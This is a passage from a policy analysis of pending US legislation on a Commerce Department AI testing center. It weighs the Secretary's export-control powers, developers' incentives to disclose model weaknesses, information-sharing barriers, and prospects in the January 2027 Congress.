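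Several of the new bills would worsen the problem of the Secretary's discretion. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the Secretary block a model's release, in addition to the existing power over chips. Supporters of a single decision-maker can answer that Congress at least knows whom to blame. Romney's bill offered a partial remedy by requiring an explanation for every prohibition, but it still left the final appeal to the Secretary. Anthropic says it didn't get such an explanation in June.

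### Voluntary testing beside an enforcer

A developer that lets the center test an unreleased model may be giving Commerce evidence for an export order against it. The developer might therefore reasonably offer the model later or share as little as its agreement allows.

The June case suggests that fear can also lead companies to give testers more access. Anthropic promised testers earlier access after the order, and Kessler used the case as a warning to other companies. Officials can see when a developer refuses to hand over a model, and developers now know that refusing could hurt them. But officials can't easily tell when an engineer decides not to mention a weakness. Having an enforcer in the same department might therefore get the center more models to test but make developers less frank about what is wrong with them.

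Moving the center out of the Commerce Department would help only a little, because its test results could still reach the department. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 also came from outside Commerce. Mandatory testing, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would remove the need for companies' consent, but they might still volunteer nothing beyond what the law requires.

Obernolte's bill for the center and the Great American AI draft would instead bar any government from regulating a developer's activity by using related information the developer gave the center. It isn't clear whether this would cover the center's own findings about a model or only what the company tells it. If it covers only what the company tells it, developers would get much less protection than they might expect. If it covers both, it could also block the use of findings that help a developer. Lutnick might not have been allowed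 to consider the center's favorable test of Fable 5's new safeguards when deciding whether to lift the order, although a court might not count lifting a control as regulation.

A barrier like this would block much of the information sharing that is supposed to justify keeping the two offices together. But the conflict mostly concerns American models. The center can send BIS its results on Chinese open-weight models without losing a developer's trust, and Obernolte's wording would let BIS use those results in the Shanghai case. Congress could protect what American companies share and still require BIS to look at tests of Chinese models.

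### The Congress of January 2027

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. Her October principles for regulating AI include a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Together with the unanimous House committee vote, this makes a law establishing the center fairly likely, probably with more than $20 million a year.

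A regulator in the Commerce Department with power over AI models has also become more likely, but it would be harder to establish. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current bills, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte. Trump, whose June order kept testing voluntary, could veto any of them. Moving testing to the Energy Department looks less likely than it did in 2025, because all three bills would put it in Commerce.

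Private auditing may begin without legislation from Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Someone will have to decide which auditors are good enough, and the clearinghouse proposal is one of the few detailed plans for doing so.

It is harder to judge whether Congress will require consultation with the center on chips. Members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in early December, and Democrats are likely to hold more. But the hearings are about where chips went, which a model test can't show. Different committees also handle the center and export controls. Bills on the center usually go to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, while Kessler testified on export controls to House Foreign Affairs and Lutnick will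 appear before Senate Banking. This may be why so few bills about testing mention BIS. It might be easier to add the requirement to a chip bill, such as Lawler's bill on remote access, but that bill will also have to start again if the Senate doesn't pass it by January.
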